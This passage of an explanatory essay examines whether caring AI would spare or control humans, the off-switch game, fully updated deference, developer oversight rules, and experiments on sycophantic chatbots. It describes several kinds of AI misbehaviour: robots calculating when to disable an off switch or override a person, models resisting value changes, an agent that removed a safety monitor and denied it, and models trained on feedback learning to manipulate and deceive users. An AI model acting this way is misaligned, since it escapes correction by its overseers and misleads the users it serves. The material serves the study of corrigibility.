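Christiano's argument depends on a single example, as he acknowledges. Humans are intelligent and somewhat kind, though no one designed them to be kind, so we shouldn't be nearly certain that an AI would not be. But we can't infer from this example how often training would produce such a mind. The example is also less reassuring because people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them. Slight kindness doesn't help a chicken much if a larger motive outweighs it. Fondness for an animal can also harm it. Breeders who liked flat-faced pugs produced dogs that often struggle to breathe.

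A better reason to expect some kindness is that developers build today's models from human writing and then train them to be helpful, so the models are not random draws from all possible minds. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that models learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" early on, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. He adds that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

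Soares's argument depends on how many more ways there are to care about people badly than to care about them well, which nobody can measure. Even if there are thousands of bad ways for each good one, that doesn't tell us how likely the good ones are. There are also far more ways to misspell a word than to spell it correctly, but most printed words are correct because writers and editors try to get them right. AI developers are also trying to get this right, and their chance of success depends on how good their methods are.

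The right kind of care might also be easier to find than Soares suggests. Another participant asked whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone. Someone worried about ruining the aliens' lives by helping could decide not to help. An AI that held back when it was uncertain would not need a perfect theory of what people want. But it would have to recognise that it was uncertain, and most of the AIs in the table don't seem to have any doubts.

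It is also unclear whether Soares's argument predicts death or a bad kind of survival. Five of the seven cases in the table leave people, or at least copies of them, alive. The argument implies that everyone dies only if the AI's idea of a person would drift so far that actual people no longer counted. Soares guesses that it would, though he is not sure he would put the probability above 90%.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part, gave a reason to expect this drift. He argued that our ancestors cared about gods in the sky, and that we stopped because we no longer think the concept refers to anything real. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "existing weak agents" was a confused concept, and redirect its kindness to something it found clearer. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, found it implausible that humans would do this. He thinks most people, even after long reflection,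 would want to preserve anyone who did not want to die.

During the exchange, Soares came to think human survival somewhat more likely. He said Christiano had made him take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, and that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. He was not sure what he would ultimately conclude.

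### Why someone might prefer the indifferent AI

One commenter thought that Christiano's trillionth of kindness might come with other human-like preferences of a similar size, such as a slight taste for watching its enemies suffer or for exercising arbitrary power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, the commenter might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on that mix of preferences. The commenter also worried that people who heard about a 50% chance of death would imagine the other 50% as a small utopia.

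Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about humans might conflict with humans' own preferences, but he thinks spite is much less likely in an AI than in a person because it brings no obvious benefit in training. The commenter suggested that spite could still arise if developers trained AIs in competition with one another or tried to teach them a sense of justice. The resulting cruelty would be a by-product of training, so it need not be as extreme as in SignFlip, where the AI maximizes the exact reverse of human values.

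Suppose extinction scores 0, good survival 1 and bad survival −b. If indifference makes extinction certain, and slight care leads to good survival with probability p and bad survival with probability q, then slight care is better when p is greater than q × b. For example, with a 40% chance of good survival and a 10% chance of bad, slight care is better if bad survival is less than four times as bad as good survival is good.

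Nobody in the exchange gave figures for p and q. Christiano's arguments mostly support the claim that p + q is well above zero, so an AI might care enough to keep people alive, while Soares's mostly support the claim that p is small. Both claims could be true, in which case slight care could be worse than none. The case that systems trained on human writing will care somewhat about people seems fairly good, but the case that people will be glad of that care is weaker, because it relies on the AI asking them what they want and accepting the answer.

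### Hinton's AI mothers

Some people want developers to deliberately put much more than a trillionth of care into AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes this as an alternative to trying to dominate AI. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes him as saying, "If it’s not going to parent me, it’s going to replace me." Fortune (2025) reported that a baby controlling its mother was the only example Hinton could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

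In November 2025 Hinton said that AI must care about us more than it cares about itself. This would avoid the problem of an AI whose concern for people is too weak to matter, but a stronger concern makes any error in it more serious. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in a critical column by TechCentral.ie, 2026). That is reassuring if the mother is good, but people couldn't fire a bad one either.

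Soares's baby raises another difficulty, because a good human mother wants her child to grow up and make decisions without her. In Hinton's picture, the mother always remains more capable than her children, so she may never stop deciding for them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses the roles. Humans would be the parents, gradually relaxing their control as the AI matured and negotiating its goals with it. People would not be treated as infants, but they would have to raise a child that might become far more powerful than they are.

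Others question whether the family comparison makes sense at all. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton's call set off a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for prediction. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would persist if it could modify its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026). He does not rely on maternal care alone, and that same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026).

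Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested how care might persist in a very small simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. People in this world get thirsty, and the child can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned. If it is and two steps remain before the deadline, the child must replace the water at once, because doing its own task first would leave too little time to help safely.

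Balogh proves that a learner whose goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person learns the same behaviour even if someone changes the labels for harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own goal. If care only scales down the value of harmful actions, a large enough reward can outweigh it. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the learner chooses among the rest. In the experiments, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and produced no harmful words in 270 episodes of a separate speech task.

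This suggests that a small amount of care could be reliable if it worked as a veto rather than as one preference among millions. But Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, which is the question Hinton raised in Tenerife. The definition of harm is fixed before training starts, and the child can't change it. It covers poisoning and failing to help in time, which is enough for a world where the task is fetching water. In a more complex world, the definition could contain mistakes that the child would be unable to correct.

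### The kind of care and the amount

An AI can care only about welfare and still be no better for the people alive today than an indifferent one. Carlsmith observes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that a utilitarian AI with enough power would have the same reason to kill people as the paperclip maximizer. If the aim is to produce as much pleasure as possible, human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms, and the AI could replace them with something that produces more.

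For Carlsmith, niceness involves responding directly to what others want. If they don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though not always a decisive one. He also emphasises respect for boundaries. He imagines law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. A nice neighbour might think this a waste, but wouldn't take over their garages to put them to better use.

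An AI with even a little respect for people's boundaries would avoid several of the outcomes in the table, such as steering human development toward its own tastes or holding people to the values of the 2020s. But people can do terrible things within their own boundaries. Carlsmith accepts that stopping child abuse or genocide can justify crossing a boundary, and that nobody has settled where all the boundaries lie. An AI would still have to judge where they lie and when to cross them, and it could be wrong.

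In his essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith asks how much such errors matter. He accepts that value is fragile when an extremely powerful AI pursues a slightly flawed long-term goal, and concludes that developers should not build such an AI. He thinks they should aim for one that follows instructions safely and refuses to go rogue, even if its reasons for refusing are strange. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for ordinary use even if it fails on trick pictures that would fool no human.

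Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, does not think this makes superintelligence safe. An AI that refuses certain actions may find a harmful one that its refusals don't cover, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than people. But an AI that follows instructions can treat people well without knowing what is good for them. If its idea of their welfare is slightly wrong, they can still tell it to do something else.

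## Does a system that acts for your good resist correction more than one that does not care?

An old argument about government implies that well-meaning rulers are harder to correct. C. S. Lewis wrote in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* that "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end", because their consciences approve. A robber baron, by contrast, might stop because he loses interest for a while or gets as rich as he wants to be.

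Lewis argued against the idea that the state should cure criminals instead of punishing them. A judge who asks what a thief deserves sets a fixed sentence, such as two years. A psychotherapist who asks whether the treatment has worked might hold the thief for two years or for thirty. Lewis had read a letter in a weekly paper in which the writer complained that prisons release offenders at the end of their term even though they will probably relapse.

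His argument makes several assumptions:

- The rulers sincerely want to help.
- The people they help can't refuse.
- Nobody asks what the criminal deserves, so only success can end the treatment.
- Only the experts who give the treatment can say when it has succeeded.

The experts' monopoly makes their mistakes hard to correct. Lewis argues that when punishment depended on what the offender deserved, anybody could call a sentence unjust. Eighteenth-century English juries refused to convict when the penalty offended them too much, and reform eventually followed. But a psychotherapist can answer a complaint about injustice with statistics on how well the treatment works. If the supposed disease is a state of mind, the psychotherapist can even count the patient's complaints as symptoms.

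Lewis gives no evidence that kindly rulers have been harder to remove than greedy ones. His comparison also depends on robber barons being lazy or easily satisfied, and a paperclip maximizer is neither. For AI, the answer therefore depends on whether the caring system is compared with an indifferent agent with a different long-term goal or an indifferent tool with no long-term goal.

### The off-switch game

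Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot that wants the best for a human would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, but it doesn't know U for certain. It has three options:

- Act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- Propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.
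- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing her, however confident it is. She will allow a good action and stop a bad one, which also serves the robot's objective.

People do make mistakes, and invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human judges wrongly 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the robot waits, the human allows 95% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 9.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or 10p − 0.5.

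| Robot's confidence that the action is good (p) | Act at once | Wait for the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act at once |

When the robot is 60% confident that an action is good, the human's power to stop it adds 3.8 to the expected payoff, and her mistakes subtract only 0.3. At 99% confidence, she has little left to prevent, so her veto adds about 0.1 while her mistakes subtract about 0.5. With these payoffs, the robot overrides her once its confidence in the action exceeds her 95% reliability.

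This is the right decision if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But suppose the robot's estimate is 0.99 when the truth is 0.6. Overriding the human then yields 2 instead of 5.5, so she loses 3.5 on average, while the robot calculates that she has gained 0.4.

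Higher stakes make the robot more cautious. If a bad action did 100 units of harm instead of 10, the robot would wait unless it was more than about 99.5% sure. But it has to recognise how bad the outcome could be, and a system whose idea of welfare leaves out freedom would not count losing freedom as a harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

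Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. The term before it is the robot's gain from the information her decisions carry about U. As the robot becomes certain of U, σ² shrinks to zero and only the loss remains.

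Later work supports this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows she is irrational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate what she wants. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

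Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has many actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

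In the game, the robot can learn more about U only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. Yudkowsky describes a more general problem, that of fully updated deference. If a system defers to people only because it is unsure what they want, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them.

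This can affect what the robot does long before it has finished learning. At p = 0.6, waiting was worth 5.5. Suppose the robot could study the human until it knew for certain whether the action was good. If it disabled the switch first, then acted only if the action was good, it would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it left the switch working, it would expect 5.7, because she would still block 5% of good actions. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch now, while still very unsure about the action.

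If the robot would find out what she wants, she might have little to complain about, unless being overruled is itself bad for her. The greater danger is a mistake in how the system learns. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, and CHAI, an alignment group at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, who also worked on the off-switch paper. It gives the example of an AI that should be optimizing human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure about the colour but certain about the paperclips, it has a reason to ask people about colours but no reason to let anyone stop it making paperclips.

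A chatbot that learned from ratings could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a writer tends to give high ratings to praise, and the chatbot treats ratings as a perfect guide to what he wants. Each new rating makes it more certain that he wants praise. When he asks for blunt criticism of his novel, it weighs that one request against a thousand ratings. Today's chatbots don't explicitly calculate in this way, and most would try to give him the criticism, but a system that worked out his wishes entirely from his ratings might not.

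Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a different attitude that designers might want, in which the AI accepts that its whole method of working out human values from behaviour could be wrong. It would let its programmers watch and correct it, rather than extract all the information it could from them and then ignore them. This is hard to express mathematically because if the designers write a particular doubt into the AI's formula, the AI can resolve that doubt by its own methods, which may themselves be wrong.

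### When the model of a person leaves something out

A system may also fail to defer because its model of a person omits something she cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies a robot that estimates how much weight a person gives to various features of an outcome, and can either obey her order or act on its estimate. The paper finds that a robot whose model lacks features that matter obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that obeys blindly. If the model has extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than it would by obeying blindly.

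Suppose a household robot's model of what is good for an elderly man includes his health and safety but not his friendships. On a cold night, he tells it to drive him to a smoky card club. Nothing in the model counts in favor of the trip, so the robot treats the order as a lapse of judgment.

The robot will also come to trust him less. If three in ten of his orders are about seeing friends and the robot counts all of them as errors, it will conclude that he is wrong 30% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. In the off-switch game, it would then override him at any confidence above 70%, instead of 95%. At p = 0.8, acting at once is worth 6. The robot values waiting at 5, but its true value is 7.5.

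This is close to what Lewis feared, because the robot concludes from the man's own choices that they don't deserve much weight. If he protests, the robot could count the protest as another error.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* suggests one way for a robot to detect the gap in its model. The robot can use maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable. With a good model, it should then almost always obey the first order. If it would disobey that order based on its estimate, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot can fall back on obedience.

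The paper favours eventually building robots that decide intelligently when to obey, since a robot with a perfect model could always do better than a blindly obedient one. Until then, the paper recommends erring on the side of obedience. Obedience mainly protects the person who gives the orders, and someone harmed by those orders may want the robot to refuse.

### What an indifferent system would do

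An indifferent agent can resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. As Russell puts it, "you can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead," and almost any other goal is also easier to reach if the agent keeps running.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer in the off-switch game has an action worth +10 by its own measure, and it expects the human to allow the action 60% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 6 and acting immediately is worth 10, so it acts immediately. Making the agent less certain about how many paperclips the action will produce wouldn't give it a reason to wait, because she decides based on what is good for her, and the agent can't learn anything about paperclips from her decision.

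Within the game, then, Lewis's ranking is backwards for this comparison. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, a caring system that knows it might be mistaken has a reason to accept correction. If it is too sure of itself, it loses this reason and becomes about as hard to stop as the maximizer.

Lewis may still be right that a system that cares about people would interfere with more of their lives than an indifferent one. The paperclip maximizer would protect its power supply and raw materials, but it would have no reason to control what people read or eat unless this affected the number of paperclips. A system that acts for people's welfare could find a reason to overrule almost any decision they make, as some products already do on a small scale.

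An indifferent tool has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate. A spam filter sorts each message as it arrives, without planning ahead. If it starts deleting job offers, someone can turn it off and it won't resist. A caring system is harder to correct than the filter if it plans ahead and is confident that its plans are good for people. But a chatbot that aims only for a high rating on its next reply has no more reason to resist shutdown than the spam filter, even if it flatters people.

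Care can therefore make resistance more or less likely, depending on the rest of the design. A long-term goal gives a system a reason to keep running, while uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to let them interfere. Some designers have tried to prevent resistance by changing an agent's goal to make it indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that earlier work by Soares and others only partly achieved this. At best, the agent had no preference between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

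All this concerns idealised agents that calculate expected values, and language models may not behave like them. But in some experiments, models have resisted changes to values they learned in earlier training. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to care about people will accept changes to how it cares.

### How developers rank care and correction

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to accept human correction even when the models think they know better. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues give human oversight priority over Claude's broader ethical judgment when the two conflict. Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use lies or sabotage to stop people from overseeing or correcting it.

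OpenAI is warier of giving its models a general duty to do good. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement asks models to use more judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, but *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that they must remain "faithful to human intent and oversight."

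OpenAI's new Model Spec has a separate top-level principle on supporting oversight, which no instruction in a conversation can override. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model must cooperate when people with the authority to do so monitor, correct, replace or shut it down. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, and the same rules protect human control over future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should say so through proper channels. The previous version, from August, already included an instruction not to make escaping shutdown a goal, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

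The same revision removed an instruction to "love humanity" while cutting style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style, and he would have given it more weight. He welcomes the section on oversight.

The Spec puts correction first because a model's judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. The robot was in this situation when it estimated 0.99 and the truth was 0.6. A robot that always waited would give up 0.4 each time its 99% confidence was justified, and save 3.5 each time the truth was only 60%. Always waiting would be better if more than about one in ten of its 99% judgments should have been 60%. Nobody knows how often today's models are this overconfident about people's welfare, but the error rate would not have to be very high to justify the rule.

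Such a rule mainly lets the company correct the model, which may not help the person whose welfare the model has misjudged. Lewis's prisoner would gain little from a rule that let the experts correct one another. The Spec deals with users separately, mostly through defaults they can change. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI wants to put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level, to give users the most discretion and avoid overprotecting them. Users can't change the top-level rules, or those OpenAI sets for a user's age or a particular product.

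In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order at once would ignore his earlier request, and flatly refusing would apply it too strictly. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait before deciding. This lets him correct both the model's idea of what is good for him and his own earlier idea.

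Written rules don't guarantee that a model will behave this way. Constantin reports that about a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which one of the company's agents got rid of a safety monitor and then denied it. That agent failed to accept oversight, but the incident doesn't show that it acted out of care for anyone.

The companies also disagree in public about how much people should voluntarily hand over to AI. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI were arguing against this. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest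 that he wants people to surrender their free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the off-switch game, such a limit would narrow the gap between the system's judgment and the human's. The system would then less often be right to override her, but it would still do so whenever it overestimated its own judgment.

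## What do experiments find when a flattering or warm model is set against a neutral one?

Researchers can test some of these worries on today's chatbots by making a model more agreeable, changing nothing else about it, and seeing how its answers or the people who talk to it are affected. Most of the harms they have measured appear when they compare a flattering model with a neutral or critical one, and fewer appear when they compare it with no chatbot.

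### How training on ratings produces flattery

Developers rarely intend to make a model flattering, but they train models on people's judgments of replies, and people like it when others agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written flattering reply over a correct one.

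Even a small bias among the raters can have a large effect on the model. If they prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 55% of the time, a preference model of the usual kind will score the flattering reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the formula from the GPT-2 experiment, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). If β is 0.05, the odds of the flattering reply over the frank one rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A model that gave the two replies equally often before training would then flatter people about 98% of the time.

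*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward this behavior.

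### Warmth and wrong answers

Companies also make chatbots friendlier on purpose, especially those they sell for companionship or emotional support. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this makes chatbots less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o itself.

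The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and the topic. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but on the plain questions the average increase was below 9 points for every topic.

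In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study, someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The gap between the warm and original versions changed when users added something personal to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
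|---|---|
| The question and some admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap was clearly larger when users were sad, which is when they might most want a warm reply.

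Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth was the cause. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm versions' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

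A possible explanation is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn the two habits together from human writing. If so, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, developers might be able to separate them by training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they have not tested this. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that messages combining a factual question with a personal disclosure may be rare in practice.

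Developers had trained the cold models to help people, and the experiment changed only the models' manner, so they were not indifferent in the sense used here. The experiment compares two ways of expressing the same aim. It does not show how either would compare with a search engine or a medical encyclopedia.

### Quarrels with other people

Unlike trivia questions, quarrels often have no right answer, so researchers who study flattery about personal matters need another standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used the judgments of other people. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the user to be in the wrong in every post collected. Eleven AI models took the user's side in 51% of cases on average.

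According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean percentage points. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate was 0%, because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict went against the user, and no percentage increase on zero can produce 51%. On a separate set of general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, which would be about 87% if the figure means points but only about 58% if it means a percentage increase.

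For the advice questions, the rates also count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. They exclude all others, including those that simply helped the user without comment. The models usually sided with the user when they took a side, but the median model explicitly took one on only 885 of the 3,027 questions, less than a third.

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them talked to a version that approved of what they had done, and half to a version that disapproved. Afterward, the group that received approval rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

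In two further experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit and read a single reply. The effects were larger, with a difference of 43% to 62% in how right people felt. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Believing that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did a friendly tone, so warmth seems to matter here only if it changes whether the reply approves of what the person did.

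The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the conversations about real conflicts, users of the disapproving version rated how right they were at about 4.2 out of 7, and users of the approving version at about 5.2. The difference could come from flattery raising the ratings, criticism lowering them, or both, depending on how people would have rated themselves without any conversation. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

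It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot could have misled them. The Reddit disputes are better evidence of harm, because other people had judged the behaviour wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that did include a neutral chatbot, with 1,099 participants and a set of conflict scenarios. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were just as ready to consider the other person's perspective. The earlier difference was in feeling right and wanting to apologise, so the results don't contradict each other. But the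 later result suggests that disapproval may have produced a good part of that difference.

### Three weeks of personal advice

A single conversation can't show what happens to people who ask a chatbot for advice every few days. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on the group, and the fourth group had none. The conversations covered topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

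All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers made one sycophantic just by instructing it to support the user's views. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with users by default, they had the neutral chatbot go over each reply a second time and remove any validating language. This made it less agreeable than the product people were using at home.

By their own report, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference of 0.19 is small, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory. Most of the other results showed no significant difference:

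- The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.
- They felt about equally well understood by other people.
- They were equally ready to admit that they might be wrong.
- Neither group was more likely to rate themselves above the average person.
- Their general mood was about the same.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people were less satisfied with friends they saw just as often because the chatbot had raised their standard. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. That group also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for advice. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers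 did not vary how well people felt understood separately from other factors, so the lower satisfaction could have another cause.

A survey of the user's mood would also miss harm to other people. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice than the other two, and people who received it reported stronger intentions to act on it. If someone drops a friend on a chatbot's advice and feels fine about it, the friend is the one harmed. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) similarly found that following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

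The sycophantic group was less satisfied than the neutral group, but that doesn't establish that people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot. Talking through a problem with an impartial listener might improve how people get on with others, so the sycophantic group might only have missed that benefit. The paper's main results compare the chatbots with one another, so they don't resolve this question.

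### Flattering advice compared with none

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) directly compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. They gave about 1,500 Americans decisions drawn from 30 standard tasks in economics and related fields, such as dividing savings between a safe account and the stock market, estimating a tax bill, or saying how much they would pay for coffee. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

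In one task, participants receive $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they send doubles, with a small chance it gets lost. Suppose people who lean toward generosity send $2.00 on average without a chat, and the others send $0.60. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already lean, this $1.40 gap should grow after they talk to a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot did flatter people. It made 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and its tone was more agreeable than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by an average of 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. At a lenient standard of significance, it shrank in 10 of the tasks and grew in one. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

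The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this effect, but people who used it did not end up significantly further apart than people who had decided alone.

Biased advice can pull people away from their own bias partly because it still contains information. About 38% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and some of these were presumably new to them. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

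People may also correct for flattery they expect. In a simplified version of the paper's explanation, a plan has a true quality v and the chatbot adds a fixed amount of flattery s, so the user hears v + s. A user who knows s can subtract it and recover v, however large s is. If the flattery rises to s + 2 without the user realising, the user's estimate is 2 too high. This fits the weaker result for the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to. It also fits the finding that people who rarely use AI moved less from their initial leanings, since they would have had less practice at discounting its praise.

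The study has limits. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so when two people move closer together on the amount, neither has necessarily made a better choice. Participants also became more confident in their choices, even in tasks where nobody can check whether they chose well. People probably have less pride at stake in the price of coffee than in a quarrel with their sister, although the results did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks.

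Conlon and Schwardmann describe a similar result in politics. In a study by Rathje and colleagues, standard models did not affect attitudes to four polarising issues, but models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider flattery and advice separately. A neutral chatbot offers the advice without the flattery, so comparing it with a sycophantic one measures the harm from flattery alone. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot measures the combined effect of flattery and advice, and useful advice can outweigh moderate flattery. A flattering assistant can therefore be worse than a neutral one but better than none, as in the invented numbers for the woman who was about to cut off her sister.

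### Examples that ignore what you think

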